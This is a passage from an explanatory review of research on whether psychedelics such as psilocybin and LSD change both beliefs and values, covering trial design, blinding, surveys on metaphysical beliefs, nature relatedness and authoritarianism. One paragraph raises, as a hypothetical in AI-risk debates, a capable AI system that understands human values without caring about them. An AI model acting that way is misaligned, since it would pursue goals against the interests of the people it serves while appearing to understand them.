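# Psychedelics and joint changes in belief and value

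## The drugs, the reported changes and the question they raise

LSD and psilocybin, the psychoactive compound in "magic mushrooms", alter perception, mood and the sense of self for several hours. Researchers have also reported changes that outlast the drug by weeks or months. Some people change their beliefs about consciousness and the nature of reality. Some feel closer to nature, shift their political attitudes, score higher on openness to new ideas or describe different personal values. If a single dose changes both what someone believes and what they care about, are the two really separate?

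### The drugs and a supervised session

Classic psychedelics are drugs that produce their characteristic effects mainly by activating the serotonin 2A receptor, a protein on nerve cells that normally responds to the brain's own serotonin. They include psilocybin, LSD, DMT and mescaline, which comes from cacti such as peyote. Much of the evidence for the receptor's role comes from experiments that disable it. The review *Sex-dependent effects of psychedelics* reports that the usual changes in perception and mood become much weaker when researchers block the receptor with another drug or remove it genetically from laboratory animals.

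The drugs also feel alike. *Acute dose-dependent effects of mescaline* cites a comparison of mescaline, LSD and psilocybin in which the overall quality of the experience did not differ, which is one reason to consider the evidence on them together. But their effects last for different lengths of time. *Psychedelic Therapies for Comorbid Major Depressive Disorder and Chronic Pain* gives four to six hours for psilocybin, eight to twelve for LSD, and only 20 to 30 minutes for DMT injected into a vein. The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses the word "psychedelic" more broadly. Its 2023 draft guide for companies running trials, *Psychedelic Drugs*, also covers MDMA (ecstasy), which is not a classic psychedelic.

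As of late November 2026, the FDA had not approved any classic psychedelic. Parrish (2026), in *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*, describes a race for the first approval between the company Compass Pathways and the non-profit Usona Institute, which are both testing psilocybin for depression. Kuntz (2026), in *NDA Submission Complete*, reported that Compass had finished submitting its application by 9 November. Some of the evidence on beliefs and values is a by-product of this medical research, because teams running safety or depression trials often add a few questionnaires on personality or outlook.

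Sessions in such trials follow a fairly standard pattern, which Rucker, Mantingh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting*. Over one to eight weeks, patients with depression came off their antidepressants and met a therapist to prepare. On the dosing day, each patient swallowed five capsules containing either 25 mg of psilocybin or a placebo, an inactive look-alike. The patient then spent about six hours with a therapist and a chaperone in a quiet room with a bed, a music playlist and an optional eye mask. Four visits over the next six weeks combined assessments with integration, which means talking through the experience and what to make of it. The amount of therapy varies between teams. In *Psilocybin with psychotherapeutic support for treatment-resistant depression*, patients had three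 preparation sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and three more after each dose. Participants therefore get a good deal of attention, music and conversation along with the drug, and any of these might also change them.

Psilocybin trials commonly use 25 mg as the full dose. A 10 mg dose also recurs, but for different purposes. In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, patients took 10 mg and then 25 mg a week later, and the researchers expected lasting benefit only from the larger dose. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) compared single doses of 10 mg, 25 mg and placebo in healthy volunteers. They point out that 10 mg is a poor substitute for a placebo because it still has pronounced subjective effects. A large depression trial that Rucker and colleagues discuss used 1 mg as its comparison dose.

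Acute effects occur while the drug is active. *Safety, feasibility, tolerability, and clinical effects of repeated psilocybin dosing* reports that psilocybin's effects come on over the first hour and a half, stay at their peak until about three and a half hours, and have largely subsided by five. They include distorted perception, an altered sense of time, loss of the sense of self and a feeling of oneness with the world, according to *Mind the gap!*. Someone who feels certain at hour three that all living things are one is having an acute effect. Her certainty then doesn't establish that she will still believe it three months later, or treat living things any differently. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues measured acute effects and later changes separately. Volunteers rated the acute experience five to six hours after taking the capsules, and answered questionnaires on personality and values on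 days 8 and 85. The body converts psilocybin into psilocin, the active compound, which has a half-life of about two and a half hours, so less than 1 per cent of it remains after a day. Any change still present on day 85 must therefore persist without the drug, for example in memory, habits of thought or some lasting alteration of the brain.

### Knowing, caring and the argument

Knowing is having accurate beliefs, including about what people value. Caring about something is being moved by it, which includes wanting it, giving it weight in choices and acting for it. People can have either one without the other. A man who plays loud music at two in the morning may know that his neighbour has an early shift and badly wants to sleep, but not be moved by it. A child who feeds the family dog chocolate may care about the dog but not know that chocolate is poisonous to it.

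Cases like these make knowing and caring look separable, in the sense that one can change or be present without the other. But they concern single facts and objects. After taking psychedelics, people report a broader shift in their whole outlook, with their convictions and priorities apparently changing at the same time.

A joint change is a change in belief and a change in value that follow the same intervention. The definition is a thin one. It leaves open whether the same individuals change in both respects, and whether either change brings about the other. With it, the argument from psychedelics against separability runs as follows:

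1. Classic psychedelics lastingly change what people believe.
2. Classic psychedelics lastingly change what people value.
3. Both changes follow from one cause, the drug.
4. So in an integrated mind, meaning one without a separate module for goals, knowing and caring are not separable.

Steps 1, 2 and 3 are empirical claims that good studies can support or undermine. Step 3 is harder to establish than it looks, because the drug's effects are difficult to separate from those of the therapist, the music and the participant's own hopes. Step 4 is an inference, and it needs the further premise that when one cause changes two things at once, neither could have changed without the other. A reader could accept all the evidence and reject that premise, or find the premise plausible but think the evidence for lasting value change too weak to support the argument.

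The argument also shifts from "believe" in step 1 to "knowing" in step 4, which leaves a small gap. A person who comes away from psilocybin convinced that consciousness pervades the universe has changed her beliefs, but a questionnaire score cannot show whether she now knows more than she did. This probably does not undermine the argument, because true and false beliefs presumably draw on the same capacities. A drug that alters belief and value together would therefore bear on how those capacities relate to valuing, even if every new belief were false.

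The question also arises in debates about risk from artificial intelligence. Some writers argue that a capable AI system could understand human values in detail without caring about them. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about an imaginary wish-granting machine, illustrates how granting a wish only as its user specified it can have terrible results. If an integrated human mind could not understand values without caring about them, critics would have some reason to doubt that an AI system built as a single network could.

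### How researchers measure change

Study designs differ in how much they can show about steps 1 to 3. Suppose, for example, that a questionnaire measures concern for strangers on a scale from 0 to 50.

In an open-label study, everyone knows which treatment they are getting. Suppose 20 volunteers average 30 points before a dose of psilocybin and 35 a month later. The drug might explain the rise, but so might several hours with a kind therapist, a hopeful mood or a good month. In a randomised study, chance decides who gets which treatment. Suppose 20 volunteers are assigned to psilocybin and 20 to a placebo, with the same preparation, room and music. If the psilocybin group rises by 5 points and the placebo group by 3, the estimated effect of receiving psilocybin is the difference, 2 points. Some trials combine the designs. Rucker and colleagues ran a six-week randomised phase, then an open-label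 extension in which participants from both groups could take psilocybin. The extension therefore had no placebo group for comparison.

Both invented studies are prospective, because the researchers enrol people before the dose and follow them afterwards. A prospective study need not be randomised. A team might enrol 500 people who already plan to take a psychedelic and send them questionnaires before and after, without controlling who takes what. In a retrospective survey, researchers collect data only after people have taken the drug. They might ask 1,000 past users whether they have grown more concerned for strangers since their first trip. The answers depend on memory and on who chose to reply.

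Hindsight can also affect the results of a randomised trial. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues measured personality before and after the dose, but assessed changes in values only at follow-up, using the Life Changes Inventory. On this inventory, people rate how much they have changed since the experience, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The researchers list biased recall among the study's limitations.

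An effect size puts results from different questionnaires on a common scale. Cohen's d, the measure most relevant here, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which expresses how widely individuals spread around the average:

d = (average change with psilocybin − average change with placebo) ÷ standard deviation

Rucker and colleagues take the standard deviation from both groups' scores before treatment. If that figure is 5 points in the invented trial, d is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.4, the average person in the psilocybin group scores higher than about 66 per cent of the placebo group. The open-label study would have given 5 ÷ 5, or 1.0, for the same drug and questionnaire, because it had no placebo group whose result could be subtracted. Small trials are also imprecise. With 20 people in each group,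 a measured d of 0.4 has a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of roughly −0.2 to 1.0. A trial of that size can easily miss a real effect, so a finding of no difference does not rule one out.

Blinding means keeping participants, and usually staff, from knowing who received which treatment. Functional unblinding happens when participants work out from the drug's effects which treatment they received. Identical capsules do little to prevent this, because someone who sees the walls move can probably tell that they took the psychedelic. If all 40 volunteers in the invented trial guessed at random, about 20 would be right; if 36 were right, blinding would have failed. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a systematic review in which fewer than a third of 112 randomised psychedelic trials had assessed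 their blinding. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA finalises psychedelic clinical trial guidance* reported that the FDA's final guidance, which replaced the 2023 draft in 2026, puts more emphasis on the problem.

Expectancy is what a person hopes or believes a treatment will do for them. In *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking*, Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from guessing which treatment one received, and they use two imaginary trials to show why. In the first, participants know which of two vitamin E supplements they are taking but have no reason to prefer either, so they are unblinded but equally hopeful. In the second, participants cannot tell whether they smoked DMT or took salvia, a different hallucinogen with often unpleasant effects. They are blinded, but those who took salvia may have lower hopes afterward, which could make DMT look beneficial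 even if neither drug had any lasting benefit.

A common complaint is that unblinding "confounds" psychedelic trials, as if the groups were no longer comparable. Loewinger and colleagues reject that description. Chance still decided who got psilocybin, so the 2-point difference in the invented trial still estimates an effect of getting it. The uncertainty concerns the route, because part of the effect may run through the hope that an obvious trip arouses. To remove that part they propose estimating the controlled direct effect:

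E[Y(1, e) − Y(0, e)]

Here Y(1, e) is the score a person would have after psilocybin with expectancy set at level e, Y(0, e) is the score the same person would have after the control treatment at the same expectancy, and E is the average over everyone. If hope accounts for 1 of the 2 points, the controlled direct effect is 1 point, and the corresponding d falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

Whether to subtract the effect of hope depends on what one wants to learn. Rucker and colleagues argue that hope may be part of how the treatment works in therapy, and a doctor might be content with that. Hope is a bigger problem for the argument about knowing and caring. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues allow that people who realised they had taken psilocybin may have reported more change in their values because of what they already believed about the drug. Such beliefs could also affect what people report about their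 views of reality. A volunteer who has heard that psychedelics make people more spiritual and more generous might report both changes for that reason, and the single cause in step 3 would then be the drug's reputation.

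## Changes in beliefs about reality and consciousness

Step 1 of the argument is that classic psychedelics lastingly change what people believe. Most of the research concerns very general beliefs: whether the physical world is all there is, whether a mind could exist without a brain, and which things have minds. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a list of statements and check whether their answers change after they take the drug.

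### The Metaphysical Beliefs Questionnaire

In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues compiled the Metaphysical Beliefs Questionnaire, a list of 13 statements that several later teams have borrowed from. Three of the statements come from earlier research on how people think about mind and matter. The team wrote the other ten after reading the psychedelic literature and interviewing volunteers who had taken DMT or psilocybin, so the list leans towards the sort of claims people make after a trip. One example is the panpsychist statement "Mind, consciousness, or soul is a fundamental quality of all things in the universe".

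The score for non-physicalist beliefs uses nine of the 13 statements. The team chose them by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding statements that people tend to accept or reject together. Each statement gets a loading between −1 and 1, which shows how closely its answers follow the shared pattern. The team kept every statement with a loading above 0.4 or below −0.4. The claim that one can visit a separate realm beyond the physical world had the strongest loading, at 0.79. The materialist claim that the mind is nothing more than the physical workings of the brain had a loading of −0.73, so agreeing with it lowers the score.

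A high score is better read as a measure of distance from physicalism than as a coherent philosophy, because someone can raise their score by agreeing both that mind and matter are two separate realms and that the physical world is an illusion produced by the mind, although these claims conflict. The score also slightly reflects values. One of the nine statements, "There are other realms of existence which are more important than everyday reality", is about what matters as well as what exists. A small part of any joint change in belief and value could therefore come from the wording.

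### Before and after a ceremony

Timmermann and colleagues advertised online for people who already planned to take a psychedelic at a retreat, ceremony or other guided session. They sent out questionnaires one week before the session, then four weeks and six months after it. Although 866 people answered the questions about metaphysics, the main tests of change cover only 122 of them. Fifty-three of the 122 had never taken a psychedelic before.

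On average, the 122 participants moved away from physicalism (d = 0.33 at four weeks and 0.46 at six months). The effect sizes were larger for first-time users, at 0.53 and 0.73. These figures are not comparable with the d from a randomised trial. The study had no comparison group, so the team divided the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The result reflects the consistency of the changes more than their size. If the individual changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.46 means that about 68 per cent of people were further from physicalism at six months than before the ceremony, and about 32 per cent were closer to it.

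The average shift in scores was modest. In the team's statistical model, scores before the ceremony predicted scores four weeks later with a coefficient of 0.75. If the correlation between the two was about that strong, the average shift at four weeks was a little under a quarter of the scores' standard deviation.

The effect was larger after six months than after four weeks, which is odd because the drug had long since left the body. Some people may have gone to further ceremonies in the meantime, or spent more time among others who hold such views. Belief in fate also rose at four weeks (d = 0.25), but in the full group the increase had disappeared by six months. This also fits a social explanation. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that psychedelic culture reinforces talk of other realms and universal mind more than it reinforces fatalism.

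To see how people with firm starting positions changed, the team also classed respondents as materialists, dualists or idealists according to which of three statements they endorsed most strongly, and counted everyone else as mixed or uncommitted. More than half of the committed materialists left that group after the ceremony, mostly for dualism or for no clear preference. Some of this movement would probably have happened without a drug, because a small change in one answer can move a person to another group. But such changes should move dualists just as easily, and only the materialists moved at a statistically significant rate. Among the dualists, 37 per cent moved to a mixed or uncommitted position, so the ceremonies seem to have weakened some dualist convictions too. People who had been neutral on panpsychism tended to come to believe in it.

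People whose scores moved further from physicalism tended to report larger gains in well-being at four weeks and six months. The new beliefs might comfort people, a better mood might make it easier to believe in a kinder universe, or a powerful session might cause both changes. The group may also have influenced beliefs, which shifted more in people who had felt emotionally in step with the other participants, though this depended on how readily they conform to their peers.

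### The trial of psilocybin against escitalopram

The ceremony study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of the drug from those of the retreat. Timmermann and colleagues therefore also analysed a randomised trial at Imperial College London that compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common antidepressant, in people with major depression. Both groups had two psilocybin sessions and took daily capsules for six weeks. The psilocybin group received 25 mg at each session and placebo capsules. The escitalopram group received 1 mg at each session, too little to cause a trip, and escitalopram capsules. The analysis covers the 59 patients who finished, 30 on psilocybin and 29 on escitalopram. They answered a shortened, five-statement version of the questionnaire at the start and after six weeks.

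Scores moved away from physicalism in the psilocybin group (d = 0.45). In the escitalopram group they rose slightly (d = 0.2), but not by a statistically significant amount. These two results don't establish that the drugs affected beliefs differently, because one group's change can be significant and the other's non-significant even when the groups barely differ. That conclusion would require a test of the difference between the two changes. Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, criticize Timmermann and colleagues for reporting no direct comparison between the groups.

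Timmermann and colleagues tested whether beliefs changed differently under the two treatments, and report an interaction between drug and time (F = 3.13, p = 0.041). This p-value is one-tailed, so it gives the probability of a difference at least this large in the predicted direction if the two treatments had the same effect on beliefs. The team defends the one-tailed test by saying that they could predict the direction from the ceremony study. A two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They don't give an effect size for the difference, but converting the F value gives a d of very roughly 0.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 1. The trial therefore provides some evidence that psilocybin affects beliefs, but its results are also compatible with almost no effect.

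Functional unblinding, in which participants work out which treatment they received, weakens the evidence further. Nayak and colleagues point out that psychedelics' spiritual associations in contemporary culture could have influenced the answers.

Timmermann and colleagues also link belief change to recovery, but their data hardly support this. Patients who responded to psilocybin shifted their beliefs more than patients who responded to escitalopram, but this is another comparison between the two drugs. Testing whether belief change goes with recovery would require comparing responders and non-responders within the psilocybin group.

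### Two surveys with opposite results

The most dramatic figures come from a retrospective survey of 2,374 people, summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes* (2022). Respondents recalled one psychedelic experience, on average about eight years earlier, and rated 45 statements as they would have before and after it, and as they did at the time of the survey. The share who called themselves believers, for example in God, a higher power or an ultimate reality, rose from 29 per cent before the experience to 59 per cent after. Agreement also rose with statements about telepathy, life after death and the consciousness of rocks, but not with superstitions about black cats and broken mirrors, so respondents were not simply agreeing more with everything.

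Two years later, Nayak and colleagues published a prospective study that found almost none of this. They questioned people who planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory, once before the experience and again two to four weeks and two to three months after it. Believers made up 46.1 per cent of the 657 participants before psilocybin and 46.6 per cent afterwards. The share of atheists and other non-believers went from 24.4 to 25.4 per cent.

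Participants also rated general claims about mind and matter and, separately, claims about which things can have conscious experience. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The first three rows are based on 623 people and the last three on 255.

| Claim | Before | 2–4 weeks after | 2–3 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality is wholly physical (materialism) | −1.07 | −1.13 | −1.05 |
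| Mind and matter are separate (dualism) | −0.56 | −0.49 | −0.67 |
| Everything derives from mind (idealism) | −0.39 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Some insects can have conscious experience | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Some fungi can have conscious experience | 0.67 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Plants can have conscious experience | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The changes in the last three rows are statistically significant, while those in the first three are not. The largest was for insects, at about a third of a standard deviation by the final questionnaire. Ratings for monkeys, cats and dogs also rose. The only general belief that changed was determinism, the view that everything had to happen exactly as it did, and the change was slight.

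Differences in recruitment may explain why the two surveys from Johns Hopkins disagree. The researchers advertised the retrospective survey as a study of belief change, so it could have attracted more people whose beliefs had changed than people whose beliefs had stayed the same. It could also have favored one direction of change. Suppose that 10,000 people take psilocybin, 500 become believers and 500 stop being believers, so the total number of believers stays the same. If "belief change" sounds like a spiritual matter, the 500 new believers may be far more likely to answer the advertisement, and the survey would then show a large shift toward belief. The advertisement for the prospective study mentioned dose, mindset, personality and setting, but not beliefs.

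Errors in memory probably inflated the effect. Nayak and colleagues noticed that respondents to the retrospective survey remembered attributing less consciousness to other things before their experience than participants in the prospective study reported beforehand, while ratings for afterwards were similar in both studies. The retrospective respondents may therefore have underestimated their earlier beliefs, which would make the change look larger. Nayak and colleagues also suggest that people who started out with less belief may have had more room to change and been more likely to take part.

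Neither point is enough to dismiss the ceremony study, since Timmermann and colleagues asked people about their beliefs in advance. Dropout is a bigger concern. If 100 people in 1,000 change their beliefs, and 40 per cent of them answer the last questionnaire compared with 10 per cent of everyone else, the final sample holds 40 people who changed and 90 who did not. The rate of change then looks like 31 per cent when it is really 10. The ceremony study lost 86 per cent of its respondents, so it could easily have this bias. But Nayak and colleagues lost even more, going from 7,989 people at the outset to 657, some of whom may never have taken the psilocybin they had planned to take. The same bias should have inflated their results too. Dropout could have hidden a real shift only if the people who changed were less likely to reply, which is possible but seems less likely.

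Differences between the studies' populations and questions explain more of the gap in their results. Everyone in the study by Timmermann and colleagues had signed up for a ceremony or guided session, while only 2 to 4 per cent of people in the prospective study took psilocybin in a ceremony. In the Timmermann study, 43 per cent were taking a psychedelic for the first time, compared with 13 to 14 per cent in the prospective study. Experienced users' beliefs may have changed years earlier. Among first-time users in the prospective study, agreement with materialism fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation at two to three months. That is close to the shift in the Timmermann study, although it comes from an exploratory analysis with no correction for the number of tests. These first-time users did not become religious and, if anything, moved slightly towards atheism.

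Nayak and colleagues asked about materialism, dualism, idealism and determinism with a single statement each. They did not ask whether there are other realms that one can visit, though statements of that kind carry the most weight in the non-physicalist score. Someone might return from a retreat sure that she had visited another realm and still have no settled view on whether mind and matter are distinct.

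The evidence supports a small average shift away from physicalism in people who take a psychedelic for the first time or in a ceremony, but it gives little reason to expect one in experienced users at home. Cheung and Yaden (2024), in *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, likewise describe the changes as often relatively small. *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* reported a rise in attributing consciousness in the retrospective survey, and the prospective study found one too. However, the prospective study had no group that went without psilocybin, and answering the same questions about ants and mushrooms three times might by itself raise some people's ratings.

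### Idealism and well-being

If non-physicalist beliefs explained why some people feel better after psychedelics, belief and feeling would be closely linked. Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024), in *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, tried to find out which beliefs are involved. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 629 who had taken a classic psychedelic. Most had wanted to relax or were curious, and only 10 per cent had a spiritual purpose. The sample is therefore less likely to consist of spiritual seekers than one recruited at a retreat.

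Participants rated 42 statements, which the team used to derive two reliable scores, one for materialism and one for idealism, roughly the view that reality is fundamentally mental. More frequent psychedelic users scored somewhat higher on idealism, and people with higher idealism scores reported somewhat better well-being. Neither materialism nor the more general score for non-physicalist beliefs connected use with well-being in this way.

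The path from frequency of psychedelic use through idealism to well-being is very weak, at 0.019 on a standardised scale where 1 would be a perfect match. Because everything was measured at one time, the influence could also run in other directions. For example, cheerful people with idealist leanings may be more drawn to the drugs. The idealism score also includes the statement "Love is the fundamental nature of reality", and agreement with that is hard to classify as a pure belief about what exists. A contented person who cares a great deal about others may well agree with it without having any view on idealism, and this would still produce a correlation between the idealism score and well-being.

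Philosophers dispute whether changes in metaphysical belief contribute to the therapeutic benefits of psychedelics. Cheung and Yaden cite Chris Letheby's 2021 book, *Philosophy of Psychedelics*, which treats these changes as a side effect of therapy that isn't necessary for its success. Letheby has since argued that they may explain one benefit, a reduced fear of death. *Embracing change*, which compared long-term ayahuasca users with non-users, found evidence against this. It also notes that the main direct evidence for the idea was a survey of 155 people in which reduced fear of death correlated only weakly with a shift towards panpsychism. Improvements in wellbeing and changes in belief may therefore often be unrelated, even when both follow psychedelic use.

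### Changed worldviews and ontological shock

Average ratings can hide large changes in a few people. Interviews and written accounts reveal more about these changes but can't show how common they are. For *Learning from boundlessness*, Argyri, Fraser and colleagues (2026) collected written answers from 90 people who had replied to an advertisement asking about significant and long-lasting changes from psychedelics. Unsurprisingly, 82 per cent said their understanding of reality had changed. The most common theme was animism, a sense of nature as alive and communicative, which appeared in 29 per cent of accounts. Only 9 per cent described moving away from a strictly physical view of the world, and 6 per cent had become more agnostic.

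This fits the prospective survey fairly well. People seem more willing to say that a tree feels alive to them than to give up physicalism. The two are different, since even a strict physicalist can believe that insects are conscious if she thinks their nervous systems are sufficient for consciousness.

Many of the 90 people also wrote about changes in purpose, values and compassion. The team found that people often mentioned animism and compassion together. The same people reported both while looking back on what they regarded as a transformation, so the link may partly reflect how they described it.

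Some people find the change frightening. Ontological shock is the disorientation that follows when an experience seems to overturn a person's basic picture of reality. In *Navigating groundlessness*, Argyri, Evans and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people chosen because they had struggled in this way, most after classic psychedelics and a few after other drugs such as cannabis or MDMA. Eight had moved from a materialist and atheist outlook to a spiritual one. One of these was an atheist when the COVID-19 pandemic began and had taken vows as a Buddhist nun by the time it ended. Four had left a traditional religion for something more mystical or magical, including one who had considered becoming a rabbi but became a pagan priestess. Two had moved from spiritual seeking to a scientific or sceptical view as a way out of the crisis.

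In these accounts, the new beliefs sometimes reduced people's motivation. Eight interviewees described emptiness, meaninglessness or nihilism, and one recalled seeing no point in showering since everyone was going to die. She presumably knew before the session that everyone dies, but how much this mattered to her seems to have changed, so her case may show a change in caring with hardly any change in belief. It also shows that people can care about fewer things after taking a psychedelic, as well as more.

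### Whether attributing consciousness is already a kind of concern

The rise in attributing consciousness is the best-supported of the belief changes, and also the hardest to separate from values. The claim that some insects can have conscious experience appears to be factual. A pest controller could come to believe it without changing what he cares about, and keep poisoning ants.

In practice, believing that animals have minds and caring about them tend to go together. *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* describes the belief that animals have thoughts and feelings as one of the strongest and most consistent predictors of people's attitudes to using them. *Nature Relatedness as an Orientation in Moral Psychology* proposes that perceiving minds widens the range of beings a person is morally concerned about. On that view, someone who leaves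 a psilocybin session convinced that beetles have feelings is more likely to care what happens to them. *Psychedelic unselfing*, a review of how psychedelics may change values, lists a greater appreciation of nature and of non-human animals among the reported effects.

Belief in animal minds strongly predicts attitudes to animal use, but the two are distinct. Researchers measure them separately, and some people hold the belief without the attitude. Attitudes may also influence beliefs. Someone who has grown fond of the beetles in her garden may rate them as more conscious because she likes them, much as people credit their own pets with rich inner lives. Nayak and colleagues mention earlier research in which people with psychopathy attributed less capacity for pleasure and pain to others. That could mean that failing to see others' feelings weakens concern for them, or equally that people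 who are indifferent to others pay little attention to their feelings.

Nayak and colleagues asked only about "conscious experience" in general, which leaves some doubt about what participants had in mind. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds usually separate experience, such as feeling pleasure and pain, from agency, such as making decisions and acting. Concern for an animal's welfare seems to depend mostly on whether it can suffer, but a participant might have raised her rating for ants because they struck her as clever. The published results also do not cover whether participants became less willing to kill insects or eat animals. The higher ratings are therefore evidence for step 1, but they do not show whether anyone became more concerned about animals.

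## Changes in closeness to nature and political attitudes

Evidence for step 2 of the argument, that psychedelics lastingly change what people value, has to come from other measures. Studies in this area repeatedly use two short questionnaires, one about closeness to nature and one about authoritarian politics. Early results suggested that psychedelics raise scores for closeness to nature and lower scores for authoritarianism. A larger study found a much smaller rise in closeness to nature, and three later studies found no significant fall in authoritarianism.

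### What the two questionnaires measure

Nature relatedness is a questionnaire score for how closely a person feels connected to the natural world. In the short version that most psychedelic researchers use, people rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is their average rating. Nisbet and Zelenski (2013), in *The NR-6*, picked the six from an earlier list of 21. Two are about experience (wanting to holiday in remote wilderness and noticing wildlife wherever one goes), and two are about identity (seeing nature as part of one's spirituality and as "an important part of who I am"). Another is about feeling connected to all living things. Only the sixth comes close to measuring concern for the environment, though it covers how often people think about the effects of their actions on the environment rather than how much they care about them.

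The longer list also included statements about attitudes to conservation, which Nisbet and Zelenski left out of the short version partly because they seemed to measure something separate. People can therefore score highly on the short version without wanting anyone to protect nature, although the two tend to go together. Among 184 students, scores on the short version correlated at 0.54 with how strongly they felt about ecological issues and at 0.41 with the environmental commitments they said they acted on.

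The authoritarianism questionnaire has five statements from a longer questionnaire about the values of British voters, again rated from 1 to 5 and averaged. High scorers want stiffer sentences for lawbreakers, think schools should teach obedience and would ban public meetings against the government. They also believe that people should obey even a wrong law and that the young lack respect for traditional values.

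Most of these statements are about what should happen, so they seem closer to values than much of the nature questionnaire does. But the answers also depend on factual beliefs. A voter who wants safe streets as much as ever might stop supporting longer prison sentences because she has read that they don't reduce crime. Her score would fall, and researchers couldn't tell from her answers whether she had changed her mind about what works or started to care more about prisoners.

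### A survey of past users

Nour, Evans and Carhart-Harris (2017), in *Psychedelics, Personality and Political Perspectives*, measured nature relatedness and authoritarianism in an anonymous online survey of 893 people. They advertised on drug forums, social media and Mumsnet, a British site for parents. About 17 per cent of respondents had never taken a psychedelic. People who had used psychedelics more often tended to score higher on nature relatedness and lower on authoritarianism, after adjustment for age, sex, education, and cocaine and alcohol use. Cocaine use had no clear link with either score, so the pattern probably isn't typical of illegal drug users in general.

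The links were weak. If two people are alike in age, education and the other factors in the team's statistical model, but one has taken psychedelics 50 more times, the model predicts that this person will score roughly 0.25 points higher on nature relatedness and 0.1 points lower on authoritarianism. Even with those other factors included, the model accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in nature relatedness and 4 per cent in authoritarianism.

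A subset of 604 people also rated ego dissolution, the loss of the usual sense of self, during their most intense psychedelic experience. People who reported stronger ego dissolution tended to score higher on nature relatedness and lower on authoritarianism. More profound experiences might change people more. However, the ego-dissolution questionnaire includes items about feeling at one with the universe and in union with others. Someone who likes to describe life in those terms will probably also agree that she feels connected to all living things, regardless of how the drug affected her.

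Nour and colleagues accept that their survey cannot show causation, because people who love wilderness and dislike authority may be more willing to take illegal drugs. Pace and Devenot (2021), in *Right-Wing Psychedelia*, add that the choice of drugs probably skewed the sample, because people most often drink ayahuasca, a brew containing DMT, in an indigenous setting in the jungle, which xenophobes are unlikely to seek out. Nour told PsyPost (2017) that linking the drugs with a modern political outlook seemed a limited way to see substances that humans have probably used for millennia, though he thought evidence was growing that they make people more tolerant.

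The survey also found only a weak correlation (−0.12) between nature relatedness and authoritarianism, so how close someone feels to nature predicts very little about their views on obedience and punishment. A drug that changed one score would not necessarily change the other.

### Seven patients before and after psilocybin

*Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin* (Lyons and Carhart-Harris, 2018) reports before-and-after scores from an open-label trial for depression that had not responded to other treatments. The researchers added the questionnaires on nature relatedness and political views late in the trial, so only seven patients, all men, completed them. These patients took 10 mg of psilocybin and then 25 mg a week later, with psychological support. Seven healthy people of similar age, five of them women, answered the same questions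 at similar intervals but received neither the drug nor the support.

One week after the second dose, the patients' average nature relatedness had risen from 3.67 to 4.14, and their average authoritarianism had fallen from 2.89 to 2.43. Both changes were still visible in the six patients who answered again after seven to twelve months. One patient said of the change in nature relatedness, "Before I enjoyed nature, now I feel part of it." The untreated group's average nature relatedness stayed at 4.02, while its authoritarianism went from 2.40 to 2.31.

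The result for nature relatedness is stronger than the one for authoritarianism. Lyons and Carhart-Harris used one-tailed tests for changes within each group. With two-tailed tests, the rise in nature relatedness would still be significant (p below 0.01), but the p-value for authoritarianism would double from 0.039 to about 0.08. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in authoritarianism also includes zero. The paper gives an effect size of 2.5 for the rise in nature relatedness, which looks like a mistake. Dividing the rise of 0.47 points by a standard deviation between 0.75 and 1 gives about 0.5.

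The two groups' scores did not differ significantly at any point. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds, because the groups started from different levels. A better test would compare the patients' change with that of the untreated people, but the paper does not report one. With seven people in each group, such a test would probably have detected only a very large difference.

Even if the patients did change, psilocybin may not have been the cause. Lyons and Carhart-Harris suggest that the care patients received from two psychiatrists may have contributed. The patients' depression scores also fell by more than a third in the week after treatment. Depression often takes away interest in most things, so a recovering patient may start to notice birds again without having acquired new values. Changes in depression did not correlate with changes in closeness to nature or political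 attitudes, but seven patients are too few to rule out a link.

Chance may also have contributed. If the patients' authoritarianism scores happened to be unusually high on the first questionnaire, they would tend to fall by the second even without treatment. This regression to the mean can look like a treatment effect.

### Nature relatedness in a larger study

Kettner, Gandy and colleagues (2019), in *From Egoism to Ecoism*, found a rise about a quarter as large in people who planned to take a psychedelic on their own initiative. Of the 654 people who answered a questionnaire a week beforehand, 315 answered again two weeks after the experience and 212 after four weeks. Average nature relatedness was 4.01 before, 4.13 at two weeks and 4.12 at four. The increase is statistically significant but only about 0.14 standard deviations. It is equivalent to seven in ten people raising their answer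 to one of the six statements by one point, with all other answers unchanged.

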